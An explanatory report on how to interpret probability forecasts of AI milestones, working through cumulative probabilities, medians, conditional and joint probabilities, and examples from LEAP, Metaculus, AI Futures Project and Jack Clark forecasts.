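# Reading Probability Forecasts of AI Milestones by Target Year and Joint Probabilities of AI Scenarios

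## What a probability by a target year states

A probability forecast of an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone gives the chance that AI will have reached a defined capability, or had a defined effect, by a given year, called the target year. The milestone might be a program that writes a publishable research paper without help, or machines that can do every human job. In this report, "by 2035" means by the end of 2035, though not every forecaster is that precise.

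*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys that asked AI experts for such forecasts as far back as 2009. Forecasters also divide 100% among several described futures, or give a probability for a whole chain of events. All of these forecasts use a few ideas from probability, and one invented example can illustrate most of those ideas.

### One forecast, taken apart

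Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% probability of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. The remaining 20% is the probability that it happens after 2050 or never.

Each of the three numbers is the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year. The 50% therefore includes the 10%, and covers arrival in 2027 as well as in 2035. The chance of arrival between two target years is the difference between their probabilities, which is 40% for 2029 to 2035 and 30% for 2036 to 2050. Those two, the 10% for arrival by the end of 2028, and the 20% for no arrival by the end of 2050 add up to 100%.

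A cumulative probability can't be lower for a later year than for an earlier one, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. A forecaster who gives 50% by 2035 and 45% by 2040 for the same milestone has made a mistake, regardless of when it arrives.

The median year is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2035. The forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2035, and she gives a 20% chance that it still won't have arrived by the end of 2050. People often shorten this to "she expects it in 2035", which misstates her view.

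Her three numbers don't settle how the probability falls on single years. This table fills in the gaps in one way that fits them:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 3% | 6% |
| 2028 | 4% | 10% |
| 2029 | 4% | 14% |
| 2030 | 6% | 20% |
| 2031 | 8% | 28% |
| 2032 | 7% | 35% |
| 2033 | 6% | 41% |
| 2034 | 5% | 46% |
| 2035 | 4% | 50% |
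| 2036–2050 | 2% a year, 30% in all | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% in all | not applicable |

The modal year is the single year with the highest probability. In the table that is 2031, four years before the median. The median is later because there are many late years, which together hold a lot of probability even though each holds little. A journalist who calls 2031 "the most likely year" is correct but may mislead readers badly, because the same numbers give a 92% chance that the milestone does not arrive in 2031 and a 72% chance that it still hasn't arrived when 2031 ends. Another forecaster could give the same 10%, 50% and 80% but put her peak in 2034, because those three numbers fix the median year but not the modal one.

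The 80% interval runs from the year with 10% cumulative probability to the year with 90%, leaving 10% on either side. It is different from "80% by 2050", which is one point on the curve. In the invented forecast, the interval starts in 2028, but its end can't be determined because the stated probabilities stop at 80% and the forecaster hasn't divided the remaining 20% between "later" and "never". If she puts 5% on never, her curve passes 90% sometime after 2050. If she puts 15% on never, it levels off at 85%, so there is no 90% year. A reader can conclude only that 70% of her probability lies after 2028 and no later than 2050.

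A span of years is usually better to report than the median alone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, which has run several large surveys of AI researchers, recommends giving the years at which the probability reaches 20% and 80%. In the table above, those are 2030 and 2050. "Probably between 2030 and 2050" shows uncertainty that "2035" leaves out, though there is still a 40% chance that the milestone falls outside that span.

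### When a second event comes in

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. The invented forecast gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance of arriving by 2050. If the milestone does arrive by 2050, the probability that it arrives by 2035 is therefore 50/80, or 62.5%. This is higher than the forecaster's original 50% only because it excludes the cases in which the milestone comes after 2050 or never. Anyone who quotes the 62.5% without the condition overstates her view by 12.5 percentage points.

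A joint probability is the probability that two or more stated events all happen. Suppose the second event is a law, in force by the end of 2035, that requires a license for systems of this kind. If the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then, and the law a 40% chance if the milestone has arrived, the joint probability is 50% × 40% = 20%. A joint probability can never be higher than the probability of any one of its events, which provides a quick check on high probabilities given to long, detailed scenarios.

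### What the percentage measures

The 50% probability of reaching the milestone by 2035 is a degree of belief. It states how strongly the forecaster expects the event, given what she knows. It is not a measured frequency, because nobody can repeat those years and count how often the milestone occurs. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, makes the same point about AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk. It explains that the figures are experts' estimates of a future without precedent and do not come from measurable frequencies.

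Imagining a choice between two bets can make a degree of belief concrete. A person says the probability of a milestone arriving by 2030 is 20%. She can bet on the milestone and win a prize if it arrives by then, or win the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. If 20% is her real probability, she should have no preference between the bets. If she'd much rather have the bag, her real probability is lower than 20%.

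Survey respondents who are not used to probabilities might write "5%" when they mean something tiny, like one in a million. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey, doubts that this happens much. She argues in *FAQ* that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels bound to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. One experiment did get far lower numbers for human extinction by showing people examples of rare events and asking for odds in the form "1 in X", but Grace says she knows of only one such finding. She also says that readers should treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates. That seems right, and it means that a difference between 20% and 22% is too small to emphasize.

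Because the number is a degree of belief, a single outcome can't refute it unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, that doesn't prove her wrong, because events with a one-in-five chance are common. If 2030 ends without the milestone, that doesn't prove her right either.

A single result still carries some information. If one forecaster gives a 20% probability that a milestone arrives by 2030 and another gives 60%, arrival by then favors the second forecaster by three to one, because the second gave it three times the probability. Non-arrival favors the first by two to one (80% against 40%). Neither result is close to conclusive.

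Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. She is calibrated if about 20% of the events to which she gives 20% happen, about 50% of those to which she gives 50%, and so on. If she makes fifty separate forecasts at 20%, about ten of the events should happen, and anything from five to fifteen would be unsurprising. Five such forecasts are almost no use for judging her, because even if she is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five events happens.

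Those figures assume that the events are independent, and AI milestones mostly aren't. If AI progresses faster than expected, many milestones arrive early together, so fifty forecasts may provide little more evidence than a handful. There are also too few forecasts with known outcomes so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy institute RAND that language models drafted and human researchers revised, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

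Forecasting skill also requires more than calibration. Someone who knows that a fifth of such questions resolve yes, and who answers "20%" to every one, is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Scoring rules, which turn forecasts and outcomes into points, are designed to detect this.

### Where the forecasts come from

Many of the numbers in the press come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and analyzed answers from 1,580 people. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions and gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone.

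AI Impacts asks for pairs of a year and a probability in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed-years questions, which give a year (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and ask for the probability. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions, which give a probability (10%, 50% and 90%) and ask for the year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round of the survey, treats both as ways of finding points on the same cumulative curve, although the two kinds of question get different answers.

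The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sends new questions every month to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, who have a verified record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. FRI also surveys members of the public.

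Some LEAP questions are conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then give the year in which they expect this agreement, if it happens at all. Like the 62.5% above, the years they name are conditional forecasts.

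Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone with an account can enter a probability, or a probability distribution over dates, and revise it until the question closes. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. Sarma and colleagues mention separate criteria there for "weak" and "strong" AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, also uses simulation models. Modelers choose a range of plausible values for each input, such as how fast AI systems improve or how much they speed up AI research. A computer then runs the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every input and recording when the milestone arrives. If it arrives by 2030 in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, the model's probability for 2030 is 20%. This percentage is the share of simulated runs, and it depends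 on the modelers' beliefs because they chose the ranges and equations. The group also runs a yearly survey in which people predict the year ahead and can later compare their predictions with what happened. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is its latest call for responses.

Finally, some individuals give a probability in an essay, talk or interview, choosing the event, year and wording themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a May 2026 statement in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a probability that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a statement often gives only one point on the speaker's probability curve and leaves the rest, including the median year, unstated.

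### The order in which to read a forecast

Someone who meets "50% by 2035" in a newspaper does best to take it apart in this order:

1. Event: what exactly has to happen, and who decides whether it did?
2. Conditions: what did the forecasters have to take for granted, for instance that no war or ban interrupts research?
3. Year: is 2035 a median year, a modal year or one end of an interval?
4. Wording: did the question name the year and ask for the probability, or the other way round?
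5. Aggregation: whose answers went into the number, and how did someone combine them?
6. Scenarios: if people divided 100% among several futures, which futures did they have to choose from?
7. Joint probabilities: do several things all have to happen, and does the number allow for the links between them?
8. Track record: how did earlier forecasts by the same people, or from the same method, turn out?

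## Checking which event is forecast and under what conditions

*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, as saying in November 2026 that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes much faster. His statement gives no probability, no condition and no way to tell whether it came true.

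Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

"Likely" presumably means that, if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, there is a more than 50% chance that such a system exists by the end of 2027. That is still a startling forecast, but it doesn't cover the explosion, which comes after this milestone in the group's own model, if it comes at all. The simulations in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

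It also matters whether a forecast includes the year it names. Before this update, Kokotajlo gave the same milestone a 50% chance of happening "before 2029", meaning by the end of 2028, so his median year was 2028.

### Four milestones and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The baseline is human performance in 2025. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

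The word "every" makes this demanding, because a system that outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but falls short in one other desk job doesn't qualify. Panelists also forecast whether a majority of them will agree, rather than the capability itself. A company could have a qualifying system for a year before selling it, and the panel could take another year to be convinced.

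A footnote in FRI's post gives a second definition, in which AGI arrives in the first year that a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but this definition has no cost limit and doesn't mention every occupation. Panelists probably answered the longer definition, because it has the detail of a survey question and the footnote looks like shorthand. Anyone who relies on the result should still check the question text on LEAP's website and quote the definition along with the number.

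Metaculus has a much easier milestone. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires a single system that can pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- a Turing test, in which judges hold a text conversation and try to tell the machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- a score of at least 90% on Winograd problems, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
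- a score at the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, not four specialized programs combined, so it must be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. There is no cost limit, and the system doesn't have to be for sale. Developers can demonstrate it directly or make a credible statement that it could meet the requirements. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

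Because of these details, the official date can differ from the date when AI gains the ability. A system that scores very well on SAT math fails the third test if its training data included twenty old exams. AI companies also have little reason to try this particular combination of tests, though the option of using a developer's statement makes this less of a problem.

Metaculus later changed the question's title. A copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023) has the same criteria under the new name. An old article that reports "Metaculus's AGI date" may therefore refer to what the site now calls weakly general AI.

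The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and participants can send text, images and audio. The other criteria cover expert knowledge, programming and robotics, including the assembly of a model car. The robotics requirement matters when comparing this date with LEAP's, because LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do anything physical.

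The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is narrower than any of these. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding, even if that meant giving up its human software engineers. The company could meet this definition while still employing engineers and finding them useful. The group's 2025 description is stronger, requiring that an automated coder "can fully automate" an AI project's coding and replace the entire coding staff. An outsider would struggle to check whether either definition had been met, and neither names anyone to decide.

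| | AGI (LEAP) | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Four tests that are easy for a typical college-educated person | Two-hour adversarial Turing test, plus knowledge, programming and robotics | An AI company would give up its software engineers before its coding AI |
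| Cost limit | Five times the cost of human labor | None | None | None stated, though a company would consider cost |
| Feasibility or deployment | Commercially available | Demonstrated, or credibly claimed by its developers | Publicly announced | Good enough to replace engineers; no layoffs required |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel | Metaculus; in a dispute, the author and two experts | Metaculus, under its written criteria | No named judge |
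| Median | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030, from two forecasters |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions on July 26, 2026, and they change over time. An October 2025 copy of the page for the easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), showed October 17, 2027. The prediction market's "expected" year of 2036 for the harder question is a mean, not a median, so a small chance of a very late date makes it later.

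The automated-coder medians are Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. In August the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier, and Brendan Halstead gave a 60% probability by January 2030, which puts his median before that date. The November forecast implies an even earlier date. An AI that can replace all of a company's researchers can also do its coding, so an automated coder must be at least as likely by the end of 2027 as a superhuman AI researcher. All the authors now call such a researcher likely by then, so the April medians are out of date.

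### How much of the gap is disagreement

LEAP's 2050 is more than twenty years after the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, but much of the gap comes from the definitions. In the same LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median expert said 2030. So one panel, answering in the same few weeks, gave dates twenty years apart for two milestones that a careless headline writer could call "human-level AI". The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics had a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

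It also matters whether the milestone is about passing tests or doing a job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations predicted. If he's right, AI could complete week-long tasks on a benchmark long before it can do so at work.

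The forecasts also come from different months. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and his co-authors call this report the biggest reason for their new dates. LEAP's panelists had answered six months earlier. It is hard to judge how much the report should change anyone's forecast because, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam's data doesn't settle the question either, since it includes little or nothing from Anthropic.

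Still, some of the gap is real disagreement. The AI Futures Project has another milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is what "AGI" means in its charts. This AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher level of skill than LEAP's 90th percentile, although "virtually all" is a little looser than "every occupation". In November Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's median expert gives only about a 20% chance of a panel majority by 2039, once the conditional answer is converted. LEAP's cost limit, its requirement of a commercial product and the wait for the panel to agree could account for a few years of the difference, but it's hard to see how they could account for more than a decade.

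### Converting the LEAP answer

LEAP's median expert gives an 80% probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" omits this condition and the 20% probability that no such agreement comes before 2100.

To put that 20% back, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

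| By the end of | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 80% × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 80% × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 80% × 75% = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the cumulative probability is 40% by 2050. It reaches 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between those years. If the probability rises in a straight line, it gains 20 percentage points in 15 years, or about 1.3 points a year. It would then be 49.3% at the end of 2057 and 50.7% at the end of 2058, which puts the median around 2057 or 2058. A curve that rises faster at first would give a somewhat earlier year.

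The unconditional probability reaches only 80% by 2100, so there is no unconditional 90% year before then. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a probability of about 40% by 2047. FRI's post doesn't give the superforecasters' 25% and 75% years, which are needed for the same interpolation.

This calculation treats "the median expert" as one person, and no such person exists. The 80% is the middle answer to one question and 2050 is the middle answer to another, and they may come from different people. Multiplying them gives only an approximation of the group's view. An invented panel of three shows how far off it can be:

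| Panelist | Majority agrees before 2100 | By 2050, if so | By 2050, unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own unconditional forecasts is 28.5%. The two methods would have given the same result if the panelists had ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who thought AGI most likely also expecting it soonest. The correct method is to multiply each panelist's answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses. Without them, "about 40% by 2050, calculated from the panel's medians" is an accurate way to report the result.

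### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures forecasts have a different condition. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with, for example, no government intervention to slow it down. The group thought this more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. It also admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear, because its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns.

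That makes the April medians harder to interpret. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030 were two years apart, and different assumptions about slowdowns could explain some of that gap. They probably weren't the main cause, because a gap remained after the group settled on one condition. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI hadn't converged. Lifland agreed that the difference had stayed about the same and called this "somewhat concerning".

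A forecast that rules out slowdowns should run earlier than an unconditional one, because the unconditional forecast also has to count the futures in which a slowdown happens. Take an invented milestone with a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 30% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, then:

chance by 2030 = (60% × 60%) + (40% × 30%) = 36% + 12% = 48%

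The median year is 2030 or earlier with the condition and after 2030 without it, so two people who agree on every number in this example could publish different median years.

There is a complication, because fast progress may itself provoke a slowdown. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the milestone is technically possible by 2030. If it is, there's an 80% chance that alarmed governments or companies hold it back past that year. If it isn't, they slow AI down only 10% of the time. "The chance by 2030" now has three possible meanings:

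- The unconditional chance is 50% × 20% = 10%.
- The chance among futures in which no slowdown happens is about 18%. Those futures make up 55% of the total (10% with the milestone and 45% without), and 10 divided by 55 is about 18%.
- The chance if nobody were ever to slow AI down, however fast it moved, is 50%.

The second number is much lower than the third because, in many futures without a slowdown, AI gave people little reason for alarm. "As fast as is technically feasible" fits the third meaning best, since it describes what the technology would allow. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen needs the first number, and has to estimate the probability of a slowdown to get it.

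The November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", differs slightly from the August one. It seems to allow for mild caution by the companies and for accidental delays, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Either condition could easily fail, and the forecasters themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowing of AI development, which their forecast assumes won't happen. Zvi is slightly more skeptical in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He also says that these timelines become longer if companies or governments act to limit progress.

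LEAP's AGI question, as FRI describes it, doesn't assume unimpeded progress, so panelists had to allow for regulation and other delays themselves. That could explain some of the gap between LEAP's 20% by 2039 and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028, but a slowdown would have to be very likely to explain all of it. Even if a slowdown always delayed top-expert-dominating AI until after 2039, its probability would have to be at least 43% to reduce the 35% to 20%, and at least 69% to reduce the 65% to 20%. Both figures are too low, because they ignore any chance that the milestone arrives between 2028 and 2039 without a slowdown. Unless a long slowdown is that likely, the two groups must disagree about how fast AI is improving.

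## Converting between years, medians and probabilities

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts usually reach the public as a single year, although he publishes the whole curve. The philosopher Toby Ord describes one of these curves in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. It is Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI as it stood early that year:

- The modal year is 2028, but the probability of arrival by then is only 27%.
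- The median year is 2030.
- The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord also splits the curve by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms 24%.

These numbers are out of date. In April the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this milestone earlier by about a year and a half, and in its next update it reported slightly shorter timelines again. The old numbers are still a good exercise because they all describe the same curve and each is misleading by itself.

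Kokotajlo's curve passes 10% during 2027 and reaches 27% at the end of 2028, so 2028, his modal year, can hold at most 17%. The year he considered most likely therefore had at least an 83% chance of being wrong. Readers who see only "27% by 2028" may be too reassured, because another 23 percentage points fall in the next two years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as December 2030.

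The median doesn't show how much probability falls in the late years. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five, yet Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance that the milestone wouldn't arrive until after January 2037. The interval "2027 to after 2050" includes the late years but sounds like complete ignorance, even though 63% of the probability falls before January 2033. If there is only room for two numbers, "28% by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033" is a better summary than the median or the interval.

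### How *AI 2027* came to be a prediction for 2027

Many people associate Kokotajlo with 2027 because of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research at a fictional American company and surpasses humans at every task before the end of 2027.

When the group started its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Eli Lifland's median at publication was 2031. When the scenario came out, co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five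 chance that things go at least that fast.

Someone who read only the *AI 2027* scenario could easily have missed that 2027 was its authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The foreword to the PDF edition gives no median and calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The website describes the story as the authors' "best guess", and a box further down says that AI's progress during 2027 "represents roughly our median guess". That sentence is probably about the speed of progress and not the date, because it adds that progress could be up to five times slower or faster, but a hurried reader wouldn't notice the difference. The authors added a note explaining the mode and medians on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

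In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old modal year with new dates based on medians. The newspapers also treated the date on the group's online model as Kokotajlo's, but the model used Lifland's estimates by default. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, the delay is about three and a half years from the old mode to Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030, but about two and a half years from median to median. That is still a big change, and the group admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

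The authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", which could also make its dates too early. Suppose a story has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage finishes in 30 months. But if the stages are independent, the chance that all five are quick is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The most likely total, and the median, is 42 months, with two slow stages. It's unclear how much this affected *AI 2027*, whose date began as Kokotajlo's median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the whole team saw 2027 as close to the modal year or at least as one of the most likely ones.

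### Jack Clark's two dates

Clark's forecast about AI that builds its own successor covers two dates, so more can be calculated from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports the probabilities as roughly 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% "by 2027", which could mean before 2027 begins or before it ends.

Clark (2026) never uses the phrase in *Import AI 455*. He says he doesn't expect the event in 2027 because AI research requires some creativity, which AI systems haven't yet shown in a major way, but adds, "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." He can hardly have meant a 30% chance before 2027 begins, since he writes earlier in the essay that he doesn't expect the event in 2026.

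The most natural reading is 30% by the end of 2027, which leaves 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points for 2028. If 2027 ends without the event, 70% of the probability is left, so the chance for 2028 becomes 30/70, or about 43%. Clark could also have meant 30% for the calendar year 2027 alone, with a little extra for the rest of 2026. If that extra is 3%, the total by the end of 2027 is 33%, which leaves 27 points for 2028 and a chance of 27/67, or about 40%. The choice between these two readings hardly matters. The reading that Clark's essay all but rules out would matter much more, because 43% would then be the chance for 2027 and 2028 together.

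His 60% is also approximate. He writes "~60%" in one place and "60%+" in another, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying "more likely than not". If he meant 65%, the chance of it happening in 2028, given that it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, would be 35/70, or 50%. A range of 40% to 50% is about as precise as this estimate should be.

Axios also describes a slightly different event. Clark's opening definition is a system that could plausibly build its successor without human help. Axios's wording, "an AI model fully training its successor", seems to require that a company has actually done it.

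The 43% is a hazard rate, the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then. Comparing hazard rates across years shows whether a forecaster expects the milestone to become more likely over time. Clark wrote in early May 2026, about 20 months before the end of 2027. His 30% chance, spread evenly over those months, is about 19% a year, so his yearly chance more than doubles in 2028. If it had stayed at 19%, his forecast for the end of 2028 would have been below 45% instead of 60%.

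Clark's yearly chance would presumably drop below 43% in 2029, though he doesn't give a number. He writes that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current technology, and that humans will have to invent something new.

### When a year passes without the milestone

The same division works for the invented forecast of 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. Suppose 2028 ends, the milestone hasn't arrived, and the forecaster has learned nothing else that matters. The 10% is gone, and she has to scale up the remaining 90% so that it adds to 100%:

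new chance by a later year = (old chance by that year − 10%) / 90%

| By the end of | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in January 2029, if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0% |
| 2031 | 28% | 18/90 = 20% |
| 2035 | 50% | 40/90 = 44% |
| 2050 | 80% | 70/90 = 78% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | 20/90 = 22% |

To find the new median, halve the remaining 90% and add the 10% that has gone. The median is now the year in which the old curve reaches 55%. In the year-by-year table from the first section, the curve stands at 54% at the end of 2037 and 56% at the end of 2038, so the median moves from 2035 to 2038. (A different way of filling in the years gives 2037, as explained below.)

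The forecaster gave a 90% chance that the milestone would not have arrived by the end of 2028, and it hasn't, as she expected. Her median has moved later only because the early years have been ruled out and the remaining probability all falls in later years. She has not become more pessimistic about any of those years, and her probability of arrival in 2031 has risen from 8% to 8/90, or about 9%.

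The effect can be large. In January 2026 her median was ten years away, and three years later it is still nine and a half years away. If 2035 also ends without the milestone, half of the original probability is left, and the new median is 2048, the year in which the old curve reaches 75%. That is twelve and a half years away, longer than the original ten. A forecaster who always gives a 5% chance for the coming year has a median that stays fourteen years away.

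A date that keeps slipping doesn't show whether the forecaster is making excuses, but arithmetic can help estimate how much of the slip comes from time passing without the milestone. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in February 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Suppose he had originally put 10% on arrival in 2025, which is surely too high. Once the year ended without the milestone, removing that 10% would have moved his median to the point where the old curve reached 55%. His later curve rises by between 11 and 12 points a year just before the median, and if the earlier one was about as steep, the extra five points would take roughly five months. The actual move was about two and a half years, so most of it was a change of mind. In November 2025 he gave a reason, writing that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

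The interval can also get wider. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if the milestone starts to look further away, because the probability then spreads over more late years.

### What lies between two stated years

The move to 2038 depends on an assumption the forecaster never stated. She gave 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050, and the table fills the gap with a straight line, adding 2 percentage points a year. This implies that the longer the milestone fails to arrive, the more likely it is to arrive in the next year. The chance of arrival in 2036, given no arrival before then, is 2/50, or 4%. By the start of 2050 only 22% of the probability is left, so the chance for that year is 2/22, or 9%.

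The other simple choice is to keep the yearly chance constant. At about 5.9% a year, the chance of no arrival shrinks from 50% to 20% in 15 years, as it should. Here is how the two methods compare:

| | Straight line | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance in 2036 | 4% | 5.9% |
| Yearly chance in 2050 | 9% | 5.9% |
| Cumulative probability by 2040 | 60% | 63% |
| Median after 2028 passes | 2038 | 2037 |

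Neither method is correct, since only the forecaster knows what she thinks about 2040. "About 2037 or 2038" is the honest answer.

Kokotajlo's curve can be used to test interpolation because his median is known. Ord's figures by presidential term give 28% at January 2029 and 63% at January 2033. A straight line between these points reaches 50% in July 2031, about seven months after Kokotajlo's actual median. Assuming a constant yearly chance instead gives a median around the end of March 2031, which is still too late. His curve climbs quickly at first and then flattens, and no method can recover that shape from two points.

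An error of a few months is harmless in a forecast like this one. Larger errors are likely when the gap between stated years is long, or when the forecaster expects a jump, such as when a huge data center is due to open in a certain year. Extending the line past the last stated year is never safe, because some of the remaining probability may be for the milestone never happening.

### One year or a wide interval

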